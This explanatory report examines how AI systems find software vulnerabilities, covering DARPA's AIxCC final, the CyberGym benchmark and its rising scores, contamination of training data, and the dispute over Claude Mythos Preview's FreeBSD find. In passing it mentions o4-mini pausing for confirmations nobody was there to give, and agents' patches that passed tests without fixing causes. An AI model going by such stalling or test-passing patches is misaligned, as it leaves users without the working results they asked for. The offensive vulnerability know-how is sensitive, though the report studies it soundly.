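Finding flaws earned Team Atlanta only about a fifth of its points. Most of the rest came from patches and from grouping its results correctly. On discovery alone, six of the seven teams were fairly close, and 42-b3yond-6ug came second while spending very little on language models. It finished sixth overall because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

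Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. The compiled test drivers for one Wireshark challenge took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori partway through the final. Atlantis kept scoring to the end, though it failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office files. Theori also lost points because fewer than a third of its patches were correct, and it would have finished second without that penalty.

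To find out how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran conventional fuzzing without any language model. They ran it for up to six hours on each test driver that led to a planted flaw, and repeated the experiment three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The organisers had made some flaws easy on purpose, to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. The contest systems found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzer missed. Conventional fuzzing could therefore find the other 32, though the fuzzer had the advantage of running only on test drivers that led to a planted flaw.

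Those 22 flaws are better evidence of what language models add. Fifteen were in delta scans, which narrowed the search by giving the systems a list of changes. Others required an input that matched a text pattern or survived decompression. A model can work out such an input from the code, but random changes rarely produce one. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of this advantage, because several teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing. But the researchers did not rerun the systems without the models, so they could not measure the models' contribution.

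Some failures were largely unrelated to finding flaws. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program ran, so systems that tested an input just once discarded a valid proof. A failure like this, or a full disk, affects the score in the same way as an inability to find the flaw, and the surviving logs are too incomplete to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that did only basic fuzzing and patching, but did them reliably, could have finished in the top three. The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding unknown flaws.

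Patches are also hard to score automatically. Zhang and colleagues gave the proofs of concept to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using a model from early 2025. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic test and found that 38% were wrong. Some capped an endless loop at an arbitrary number of repeats without fixing its cause. Others prevented the crash but changed what the program did. The more accurate contest systems still got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong.

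### The flaws nobody planted

DARPA had expected the systems to find real flaws as well as planted ones, and its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) has a section on zero-day vulnerabilities. In August 2025, DARPA reported that the systems had found 18 real flaws in the final, 6 in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without first producing a proof of concept, and none of the C flaws. Six flaws are too few to show that real bugs in C are harder to patch, especially since the systems did patch planted ones.

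Carney's slides label one of the C flaws "replay - SystemD" without explaining the term. In its written results, DARPA says that maintainers discovered and patched one of the six flaws in parallel. These are probably the same flaw, in which case "replay" means that the systemd developers were also finding and fixing what a contest system found. The system could still have found it independently, but if the developers found it first, it was no longer a zero-day vulnerability when the system reported it.

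Someone then had to check the finds, including whether each flaw existed in the original project, because a crash in a modified copy might come from code that the organisers had added. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in a non-profit group, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which chose the security firm Ada Logics to do the checking. Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues, while Zhang and colleagues list 25, in ten projects. The totals may differ partly because people count related crashes differently, since about half of the 25 are in two Java libraries, PDFBox and POI.

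Most of the listed flaws look fairly minor. The Java ones mainly make a program run out of memory or nest function calls too deeply. An attacker might use them to crash a service, but usually not to take control of it. Of the ten C flaws, four are integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. Only two, in the curl and Wireshark challenges, are buffer overflows, the kind of memory error most likely to give an attacker control. The same code may contain more serious flaws, but the contest systems did not find many.

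Kudu Dynamics, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and Ada Logics reported the flaws to the maintainers under coordinated disclosure, with the usual 90-day limit, and included proofs of concept and advice on fixes. According to Zhang and colleagues, every flaw has been reported, but the disclosure process, which began shortly after the August 2025 final, was still under way when the analysis appeared in 2026. The analysis therefore lists the projects and the types of error but omits the details, so outsiders cannot yet use the analysis to judge how serious each flaw is.

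### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The 86% is the share of planted flaws that the systems found between them, and there is no such figure for the real ones. The Fuzzing Brain team reports on its website that other teams also found four of its six zero-days. This overlap suggests that the systems were finding the same easier flaws, but it does not show how many flaws none of the seven systems could find.

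The 86% can serve as an estimate of recall on real flaws only if the planted flaws resemble natural ones. In some ways they do. The organisers wrote new flaws to avoid training-data contamination, but they modelled most of them on past vulnerabilities, covered 34 types of error, and planted them in real code.

Other planted flaws were closer to capture-the-flag puzzles. In his blog post *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a contest task for which the organisers had added support to curl for an invented protocol with "totallyfine" in its name. Some of the planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues examined were backdoors marked with the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them. Neither the contest systems nor the fuzzer found two flaws in curl that required an input scrambled or encrypted in several steps, so the artificial flaws were not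 always easier to find.

In the delta scans, the systems also had less code to search than developers often face. The sets of changes that contained a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million.

A bigger difference is that many of these projects had been fuzzed long before the contest, so developers had already fixed many of the flaws that a fuzzer can reach easily. The planted flaws were new, and conventional fuzzing found more than half of them within hours. A system's recall is therefore probably much lower on the flaws that remain in well-tested code than on planted ones.

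At least eight challenges in the final contained no planted flaws, so they most resembled an ordinary search for unknown vulnerabilities. Going by Zhang and colleagues' list, the seven systems found two real flaws in these challenges, one in a Google tool for converting health data and one in HertzBeat, a monitoring program. The other 23 real flaws came from challenges that also had planted flaws. Each search lasted 12 hours at most, so these results do not show what a longer one would have found.

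### The systems since the contest

All seven finalists have published their systems as open-source software, as the rules required. AIxCC, the contest's online archive, also provides the challenges, the software that ran the contest and a benchmark based on it. Trail of Bits has released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside a further $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, to put the systems to use in critical software. OpenSSF has since formed a group to host and develop the systems, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

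The Fuzzing Brain team has since searched for unknown flaws outside the contest. FuzzingBrain reports 62 finds in 26 open-source projects, including the printing system CUPS and Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them (69%) and fixed 36, and the confirmed share could rise. These are the team's own figures, but they suggest that its system was useful beyond the code the organisers prepared.

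Zhang and colleagues expect the stronger language models released since the final to allow simpler systems, because these models can do work that the teams had to divide into many steps. They still recommend combining models with conventional tools, since a model can report a flaw that isn't there or give a different answer each time it runs.

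## CyberGym, a test on known bugs that turned up unknown ones

DARPA's organisers had to write most of their planted flaws themselves, and the final contained only 63. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a much larger test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from 1,507 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a project's code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Developers had fixed every flaw at least three months before the team included it, so the benchmark itself tests skill on known vulnerabilities. However, some of the agents' inputs crashed programs through flaws that nobody had reported.

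### How the benchmark works

OSS-Fuzz stores the input that caused each crash it finds and retests it on later versions of the project. When the crash stops, the fix must be among the previous day's changes. The Berkeley team tested the stored input on those changes to find the first one that stopped the crash, which gave them the code from just before and after the fix. GPT-4.1 then turned the developers' note about the fix into a description of the flaw. It also screened out notes that were too vague or covered several problems, and a manual check of 300 cases suggested that about 96% of those it kept were good enough.

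The median description has 24 words, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. According to one description, a function that reads MNG image files has a flaw that appears when a certain part of the file is shorter than five bytes. An agent using GPT-4.1 searched the code for the names in the description, found a sample MNG file among the project's own tests and installed a tool to inspect its bytes. It then built a file with that part shortened. The first version didn't crash the program, but after the agent added a zero byte, the program crashed and AddressSanitizer reported a read past the end of a block of memory.

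To score an attempt, the benchmark runs the input on the old and fixed versions of the program, both built with sanitizers. The attempt succeeds if only the old version crashes. No person or language model has to judge the result, but the method works only for flaws that a sanitizer can detect. The benchmark therefore covers memory errors, almost all of them in C and C++ programs, and leaves out faulty password checks, weak encryption and most website flaws.

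The team can make the task easier or harder by changing what the agent gets.

| Level | What the agent gets | Real situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The old code only | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The old code and the description | Working from a public report that has no proof of concept |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of where the program crashed | Working from a detailed report |
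| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the fixed code | Attacking users who have not yet installed a fix |

Wang and colleagues compared the levels using GPT-4.1 and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness. The agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and far more at levels 2 and 3. The level 0 score understates how often the agent finds any flaw, because finding a different flaw in the old code earns no credit if the fixed version still contains it. The flaws reproduced at level 0 included 5 of the 142 published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and these small successes encouraged the team to look for unknown flaws.

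Level 1 is the main test, and developers usually publish results for this level. Among eleven models running in OpenHands with little or no extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 17.9%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% on a 300-task sample. Three models trained specifically for software repair scored 2% or less. The agents did worst on flaws that need a long input. They reproduced only about 10% of those for which OSS-Fuzz's own input was over 100 bytes long, and such flaws make up two-thirds of the benchmark.

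These scores also depend on things other than knowledge of security. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 2.5% of the tasks, partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation when no user was there. The models also solved different tasks, and together the eleven solved 27.2%. GPT-4.1 scored about the same in each of four harnesses, but it often solved tasks in one that it missed in another, so the four together solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

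### Crashes in the fixed version

The agents could test their inputs only on the old version of the program and were instructed to stop as soon as it crashed, so they couldn't tell if they had triggered the wrong flaw. The scoring program detected these cases afterwards, because the input also crashed the fixed version. Across all its experiments, the team found 759 of these crashes in 60 projects and counted each as a failure.

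An input might crash the fixed version for two main reasons. The agent may have found a separate flaw, or the fix may have been incomplete, so that a slightly different input still triggered the original flaw. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues used a program to compare the sanitizer's report for each new crash with its report for the original flaw, then checked the closest matches by hand. They found 18 incomplete fixes in 15 projects. In GDAL, a library for working with maps, the agent's input crashed the supposedly fixed version at the same place in the code.

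To look for unknown flaws, the team ran all 759 inputs on the latest version of each program. Only 35 still caused a crash. The other 724 had exposed flaws that later changes to the code had removed. After tracing the causes of the 35 crashes and removing repeats, the team had nine flaws that nobody had reported. These had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days, or more than two and a half years.

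Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks started by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a version of *CyberGym* with a separate "New Vuln" score for inputs that also affect the fixed version. In the Berkeley experiments, fewer than one in twenty such inputs still worked on the latest version, and several of those triggered the same flaw. The score is therefore best read as a count of possible new vulnerabilities that still need checking.

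The nine flaws are good evidence that agents can come across unknown flaws while working on something else. They are weak evidence of how well the agents search, because the descriptions had directed them to parts of the code where a flaw had already been found. The number also depends on how many attempts the team made. The experiments covered eleven models and four harnesses, used 1,000 hours on H100 processors, and cost over $40,000 in fees to model providers.

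### The search of 431 projects

The team then searched deliberately for unknown flaws. They took the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports, with 1,748 programs to test in total, and gave agents the code without any description. The agents used OpenHands with either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, and GPT-5 was set to reason at length.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 16 | 56 |
| Distinct unknown flaws confirmed | 7 | 22 |
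| Found by this model alone | 3 | 18 |

Four flaws appear in both models' totals, so the search found 25 in all. The remaining crashes may include duplicates, already reported flaws, and harmless faults. The team confirmed the flaws by hand and reported them to the projects' maintainers. When Wang and colleagues wrote up the results, maintainers had fixed 10 of the flaws from the two parts of the study, and 4 had CVE records. Outside confirmation was therefore still limited, though a repeatable crash under a sanitizer is harder to dispute than o3's written reports in Heelan's experiment.

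The nine accidental finds bring the total to 34. Other totals circulate because the paper has changed. An earlier version listed 15 flaws, from experiments that did not include GPT-5. Most of the increase comes from the 18 flaws that only GPT-5 found in the open-ended search. The later version also gives two counts of the accidental finds. Its introduction lists 10 unknown flaws and 17 incomplete fixes, which makes the total 35, while the detailed results list 9 and 18. Both pairs add up to 27, so the team probably moved one flaw from one group to the other. One of the 18 incompletely fixed flaws still affects the latest version of its project, and it is hard to classify because the developers knew about it but believed they had fixed it.

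Most of the 34 flaws look minor. Thirteen are null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use a memory address that was never filled in. Eleven are stack overflows, usually caused here by deeply nested input that makes a program call its own functions until it runs out of space. Both kinds normally just crash the program. Eight let the program read memory it should not, which can leak data, as Heartbleed did. The other two, a write outside a block of memory and a block freed twice, are the kinds that most often let an attacker take control. The unplanted flaws in DARPA's contest were similarly minor.

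The yield was also low. GPT-5 found 22 flaws in 1,748 programs, or about one for every 80. This is partly because OSS-Fuzz had been testing these projects continuously, so the easiest crashes were gone. Many of the projects, such as etcd and containerd, are also written largely in Go, which prevents most memory errors. A few, such as oss-fuzz-example, exist only to demonstrate fuzzing. The rate would probably be higher on C programs that nobody had fuzzed.

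### Whether the score predicts new finds

Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy" for what agents can do in the real world, because the model with the higher score also found more unknown flaws. GPT-5 scored 22.0% at level 1 and found 22 such flaws, while GPT-4.1 scored 9.4% and found 7. The difference in the number of flaws found is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5 found 18 of the 21 flaws that only one model found, and if the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than twice in a thousand tries.

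But this compares only two models. Even if the score had nothing to do with finding unknown flaws, the higher-scoring model would have found more of them half the time. GPT-5 was also allowed to reason more than GPT-4.1, which could have raised both its score and the number of flaws it found. A convincing test would need perhaps ten models of varying ability, each with the same budget and the same list of projects.

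Another reason for caution is that every flaw in CyberGym came from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer was able to find it. The unknown flaws in the same projects are the ones OSS-Fuzz has not yet reported, and they may be harder in ways the benchmark does not test. GPT-4.1's results are consistent with this: it found the intended flaw in 3.5% of level 0 tasks, but only one unknown flaw per 250 programs (0.4%) in the open-ended search. Some of that gap must come from programs that had no memory errors to find, but how much is unknown.

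The level 1 score also leaves out much of what a search requires. The description tells the agent roughly where the flaw is and what kind it is, so the agent never has to choose among hundreds of functions or decide when to give up on one. A low score can also mislead, as o4-mini's habit of waiting for permission shows. The score can probably distinguish weak models from much stronger ones, but it does not predict how many unknown flaws a model will find. The two models that Wang and colleagues compared are too few to show whether a ten-point gain means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

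### From about 20% to 83%

Scores at level 1 have risen quickly since the first results. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a page that collects published results, lists several from February 2026. LLM Stats, a similar site, ranked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first in its latest update, from June 2026. The table combines these figures with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Harness | Score | Published or listed |
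|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | 9.4% | 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 17.9% | 2025 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | OpenHands | 22.0% (300 tasks) | 2025 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | OpenHands | 39.4% | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 50.6% | February 2026 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | SageAgent | 60.2% | February 2026 |
| GLM-5.1 | Not listed | 68.7% | June 2026 |
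| GPT-5.5 | Not listed | 81.8% | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not listed | 83.1% | June 2026 |

Better models explain only part of the rise. GPT-5 appears three times, with scores from 22.0% to 60.2%, so changing the harness and settings can nearly triple a model's score. Scores also depend on the number of tries. The leaderboard on CyberGym's website counts a task as solved if any of the agent's tries succeeds, and lists the number of tries in a separate column. If an agent had a 20% chance of solving each task on a single try, ten independent tries would raise its score to 89%. The real gain would be smaller because some tasks are nearly impossible for a given agent, but a score is still hard to interpret without the number of tries.

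Most of the figures also come from the companies that built the models. LLM Stats marks all seven results on its list as self-reported and none as verified. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on a group of models trained for cyber work, also uses the developers' figures for closed models, but it tests open models in the same set-up. Self-reported scores can be accurate, and anyone with enough money can check them for a model that is on sale. But each company chooses its own harness and budget, so a difference of a few points between two companies may come from those choices.

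The top scores on level 1 are now too close together to separate the best models well, and the security company depthfirst calls the level saturated. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that this can happen well below 100%, because faults in the test cause some of the remaining failures. The company found cases in which the description, the fix and the reference input did not agree, and others in which an agent's input triggered a different bug. It sells security products and has an interest in harder tests, but the Berkeley team's own figures support its point. If about 4% of the descriptions are inadequate, as the manual check suggests, success on around 60 tasks may depend partly on luck. By comparison, the 1.3-point gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is about 20 tasks on the full benchmark.

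Level 1 is still useful for checking whether a cheaper or smaller model is catching up and for tracking progress during development. The Feyospace team picked out 200 representative tasks because running all 1,507 after each round of development took too many resources. Such use also makes the test lose its value sooner, since developers tend to keep the changes that raise the score. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between flaws published before and after the models' training data ended, but they tested models from 2025, and the newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April of that year. Most of the strongest models now have the ability that a high level 1 score confirms. Level 0 and searches of current code remain harder, and Anthropic has tested Claude Mythos Preview directly on unknown flaws.

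### Irregular's finds in Soft Serve and QuickJS

Like the Berkeley researchers, Irregular found its three new flaws by accident while testing for something else. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code. CVE-2025-64494 let an attacker insert terminal control codes into text that the program displayed. Terminals obey these codes, so they can hide or fake what the user sees on the screen. CVE-2025-64522 was in the feature that sends a message to another web address when a project changes. By choosing the address, an attacker could make the server contact machines that the attacker could not reach directly, such as those on a company's internal network. The third flaw, CVE-2025-63998, was a use-after-free in QuickJS, the same type of error that Heelan found in the Linux kernel.

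Neither Soft Serve flaw is a memory error, so a sanitizer would have reported nothing and CyberGym's scoring would have missed both. A test that covers such flaws needs another way to confirm success, such as a machine that records whether the server contacted it. The third find is a little more impressive because it was in QuickJS, which OSS-Fuzz tests and the Berkeley team searched.

Irregular's account is much weaker evidence of ability than the Berkeley paper because the company does not name the models, give the number of runs or report how many of the system's other warnings were false. Its experience still suggests that any evaluator who tests capable agents on current software should plan for them to find real vulnerabilities, and have someone ready to check and privately report them.

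### Tests that go beyond the crash

CyberGym stops once the program crashes, and newer benchmarks cover what comes before and after. *CyberGym-E2E* (short for "end to end") has agents find a flaw, write a proof of concept and repair the code. It began with 615 past flaws from 120 open-source projects and has since grown to 920 tasks. An automated process that uses AI agents turns public records of flaws into test environments, so the benchmark can grow without the hours of manual work that each flaw in CVE-Bench required.

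Wang and colleagues left repairs out of the original benchmark because repairs are hard to score, as the organisers of DARPA's contest found. Vals AI, a company that compares models, runs a benchmark that scores agents on repairing flaws collected after the period CyberGym covers. A patch passes if the program builds, the original input no longer triggers the sanitizer, and the program gives the same results as the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent has not seen. The last check would catch many patches that just switch off the faulty feature.

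ExploitGym, by contrast, tests the development of a full exploit, which may not be possible for most of the 34 unknown flaws. The Feyospace team ran both kinds of test but based its numerical comparisons on CyberGym and capture-the-flag puzzles, and used ExploitGym to probe the limits of what its models could do.

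## ZeroDayBench and other ways to keep answers out of the training data

Every flaw in CyberGym had been public for at least three months before the Berkeley team included it, so a model may have seen the answer during training. This kind of training-data contamination makes a test a poor guide to what a model would find in code with no reported flaws, though the test can still show what the model does with published flaws, which matters to anyone who has not installed the fixes. To reduce contamination, testers can use flaws published after the model's training data ends, plant new ones, search for unknown ones, or keep the test private.

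### How an answer reaches a model

A CVE record alone can reveal a lot about a vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007), a Spanish government copy of a CVE record, describes a flaw in MIT's version of the Kerberos login system. One sentence gives the type of error, the function and file that contain it, the affected versions and the kind of message that triggers it. An agent working on CyberGym's main task gets about as much information.

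The patch is more precise because it shows which lines the developers changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call it "a roadmap to the bug". They worry about attackers who study a patch and then target people who have not installed it, but a model trained on the patch has the same information. Researchers may also publish a write-up of how to exploit the flaw, and sometimes the exploit code. For many serious flaws, a complete answer is easy to find. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, built a benchmark from 344 flaws in browsers and the Linux kernel, each with a public report that included a working proof of concept and a link to the fix.

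In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document Anthropic's model drawing on such material. When asked to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086. This was probably part of an experiment in the same article, in which the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded.

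Carlini and colleagues describe two of these exploits in detail and concede that the model may have drawn on prior knowledge of the flaws. They doubt that it did, because it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished flaws. The argument is reasonable, but most of those other exploits were still secret when the article appeared in April 2026, so readers could not check the comparison. The researchers could tell that the model had information about the walkthroughs because its output mentioned them. If a model uses what it has learned without mentioning it, the log may show no sign of this.

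### Flaws published after the training data ends

A simple way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ends. A model that is mostly repeating answers should do much worse on the newer flaws. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the four models for which CyberGym had more than 50 newer flaws.

| Model | Flaws published before the cutoff | Flaws published after it |
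|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Together, the models solved 8.0% of the older tasks and 6.6% of the newer ones. This is good evidence that they were not relying mainly on remembered answers, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two-fifths, and with two fewer successes on the newer flaws, the drop would have been significant at the 5% level on both of the team's tests. Newer flaws may also be easier or harder than older ones for other reasons, which could hide contamination or be mistaken for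 it.

Wang and colleagues add that reproducing a flaw takes complex reasoning that nobody has published. This is probably true of most CyberGym tasks, since fuzzers found the flaws and few people publish walkthroughs of ordinary fuzzer crashes. It is less true of famous flaws such as CVE-2024-1086.

CyberGym's most recent flaw dates from April 2025, so the benchmark has nothing unseen for a model trained on data from 2026. Lee and colleagues address this by automating the creation of tasks. Their system collects reports from public bug trackers, then has coding agents rebuild the old version of the program and check that the published proof of concept still works. It keeps a flaw only if the proof of concept crashes the old version and the official fix prevents the crash. For V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the team started with 450 security reports and ended with 103 tasks.

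SEC-bench Pro gives the agent the part of the source code to search, the type of flaw to look for and the kind of error to produce, but not the proof of concept or the cause of the flaw. The agent has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58%), GPT-5.4 solved 134, and GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, solved 13. But the tasks for Firefox's JavaScript engine draw on public advisories going back to 2018, so a score on the whole set may reflect memory of training data as well as skill. To reduce the effect of memory, a tester would have to count only the flaws published after the model's training cutoff, which would make the test smaller.

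Grading can also favour agents that remember a published answer. CyberGym accepts an input only if it crashes the old version and not the fixed one, and a published proof of concept passes this check because the benchmark's builders used it to select the task. An agent that reaches the same flaw by a new route may fail if the official fix didn't block that route. Lee and colleagues found that a strict rule of this kind would have rejected 204 of the 464 successes in their experiments, mostly by the strongest agents. Some would have been rejected for unrelated reasons, such as the fixed version exiting with a harmless error. The team instead ran each input on the old, fixed and latest versions and had a language model judge whether the crash matched the intended flaw. Manual review found that the judge had missed 13 successes and wrongly accepted four attempts.

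### ZeroDayBench, planted flaws and private tests

The organisers of DARPA's contest wrote their own flaws because newly planted flaws have no published report. If the surrounding code is public, a model that remembers the original file could still notice that the test copy is different and pick out the planted flaw without understanding why it is dangerous. Organisers can make this harder by also adding harmless changes.

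The planted flaw may also resemble an old one. Lee and colleagues list ZeroDayBench and CVE-Bench among the benchmarks built by hand from real CVE entries. A real CVE entry can provide an unseen flaw only if the test's builders alter it or recreate it elsewhere. For example, they might remove a length check from an unrelated program to recreate the missing check behind CVE-2007-3999. No advisory describes the new flaw, so the model can't have learned its location in training. But the training data may include many other missing length checks, so the test measures how well the model recognises this one in unfamiliar code. The more closely the new flaw resembles the old one, the more that training helps. A prompt that names the type of error also makes the flaw easier to recognise.

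Such a test still has value, since human experts also find flaws by recognising familiar mistakes. But to interpret a score on ZeroDayBench or a similar benchmark, readers need to know how much the builders changed each flaw and how much the agents were told.

Another option is to keep the test secret. Heelan's test of o3 on a kernel flaw he had found himself was much like a private test with a single task, and XBOW had new puzzles written that no model could have seen. A private test can include an answer key, so testers can measure recall and use the same tasks on several models. But outsiders cannot check the tasks for mistakes, and even CyberGym's public tasks turned out to contain some. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a tester who runs a commercial model sends the questions to the company that operates it and has to trust the company not to use them in later training.

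| Design | What it rules out | What the model may still know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published after the cutoff | Having learned the published report | The surrounding code and similar older flaws | Few flaws qualify, and each new model needs a new set |
| Planted flaws | Having read about that flaw | The original code and the flaw it was modelled on | Skilled work, and flaws that may not resemble natural ones |
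| Search for unknown flaws | Having read a report of that flaw | Near copies, fixes in related code and overlooked bug reports | Expert checking, with no way to measure recall |
| Private test | Having read the answers, as long as they stay secret | Similar public flaws | Outsiders have to trust the result |

These designs work better in combination. For example, a tester could use a private set of planted flaws to estimate how much an agent misses, then have the same agent search current software to check that it can also find natural ones.

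### Whether finding an unknown flaw must be genuine

Anthropic's researchers switched to testing models on unknown flaws because Mythos Preview had reached the top of most of their existing benchmarks, and because a model may succeed on known flaws by remembering them. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine" because a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have appeared in the training data.

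This is right only in a narrow sense, because the training data may contain something close to the answer, such as a report of the same mistake in related code or a fix that nobody carried over from another project. It may also contain a public bug report whose importance nobody recognised.

A dispute over one of Anthropic's best-known finds concerns the first two possibilities. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, that lets an attacker take control of a machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues say the flaw is 17 years old. *Mythos 'Discovered' a CVE Already in Its Training Data*, a critique of the find, traces the vulnerable code to software that Sun Microsystems developed in the 1980s and links the flaw to the 2007 Kerberos flaw.

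| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | CVE-2007-3999 | CVE-2026-4747 |
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Login method it handles | RPCSEC_GSS | RPCSEC_GSS |
| Mistake | A long message overflows a buffer on the stack | A message of up to 400 bytes overflows a 128-byte buffer on the stack |
| Where the code runs | An administration program and some other software | The core of the operating system |

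The stack is the part of memory where a program keeps temporary data and records where to continue when a function finishes, so an overflow there can let an attacker redirect the program. MIT (2007) described the Kerberos flaw in a public advisory. In *rpcsec_gss*, FreeBSD's note on its fix, markj (2026) explained that the function copied the message without checking that the buffer was large enough. The fix added that check.

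The two flaws are very similar, and the function names suggest that the code has a common origin. If the FreeBSD flaw is 17 years old, it dates from about 2009, after MIT had published its advisory, so a developer who knew about the Kerberos flaw could have avoided or caught this one. Mythos Preview had very probably seen some version of the 2007 record in training, since it has been public for almost two decades and many websites have copies.

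None of this proves that the model used the old record. A missing length check before a copy is one of the most familiar mistakes in C, and a capable model could recognise it without having heard of the Kerberos flaw. A reference to the older flaw in the model's log, like the reference to the walkthroughs for CVE-2024-1086, would be some evidence that the model used the record, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that it didn't. A stronger test would compare two models trained on the same data except for the Kerberos material, but that would be far too expensive for a single flaw.

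The FreeBSD flaw still counts as a zero-day vulnerability, because FreeBSD's developers didn't know about it and had to write a fix. The advisory had been public since 2007, but no human expert had used it to find and report the flaw. Google built the first version of Big Sleep for this kind of variant analysis. Finding a near copy of a known flaw is a real and dangerous ability, even if the model did it partly from memory.

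The similarity matters more when someone uses the find to predict how the model would do on unfamiliar code. It also affects the evidence for discovery more than the evidence for exploitation. Mythos Preview then wrote a working exploit, which required working out values specific to the FreeBSD server it was attacking. A description of a flaw in a Kerberos administration program would have been little help with that.

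Overlooked bug reports are harder to trace, but Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that shows how one could mislead a tester. In November 2024, an automated fuzzer found an error in ipset, a part of Linux that handles lists of network addresses. The fuzzer reported it as a read outside a block of memory, because the sanitizer stops at the first bad access. But the code then writes to the same wrong location, which is much more serious because it lets an attacker change kernel memory. Anthropic gave the model this flaw as a known one, so there was no false claim of discovery. If a model had reported the write as a new find, a tester who searched only for earlier reports of a write could have missed the fuzzer's report.

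Testers also have to check that the developers didn't already know about a flaw. While working on SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues found three real flaws beyond the ones they were testing for. Two, in V8, were new, and one of the team's finds, which allowed an escape from V8's sandbox, earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. The third, in Firefox's engine, duplicated a bug that somebody had already reported. A duplicate isn't a zero-day, but it isn't necessarily a sign of contamination either, because browser developers usually keep such reports private until they release a fix.

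A model may know a program well even if its training data contains no near copy or earlier report of the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on material like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, major browsers and the Linux kernel. Most public searches for unknown flaws use this kind of software, so their results may overstate how well the same model would do on industrial control systems, medical devices or a regional bank's own programs.

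Closed-source software offers a partial check, because a model is unlikely to have seen code that its owner never published. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct approximate source code from closed-source programs and then search it for flaws. They report finding flaws in browsers and operating systems, but none had a public fix at the time, so outsiders had little to examine. People have also written a great deal publicly about how these major products work, so a private program that nobody outside a company has seen would be a stricter test.

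### Why an unknown flaw can only be used once

An unknown flaw stops being a clean test soon after someone reports it. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), the company's record of the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic told the developers on 19 March 2026 and FreeBSD released a patch on 25 March. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues published a detailed explanation of the flaw and the exploit. Less than three weeks after Anthropic told the developers, the flaw had a patch, a CVE record and a public walkthrough, much like CVE-2024-1086. Anthropic released its original report on 2 June.

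Training data from the summer of 2026 may include all of this, so if a model trained on it found the FreeBSD flaw again, that would be weak evidence of its ability to search for flaws. The flaw remains a fair test for models whose training data ended before the patch, if they cannot look up the answer on the web. But those are older models, and tests before a release are usually meant to measure what the newest one can do.

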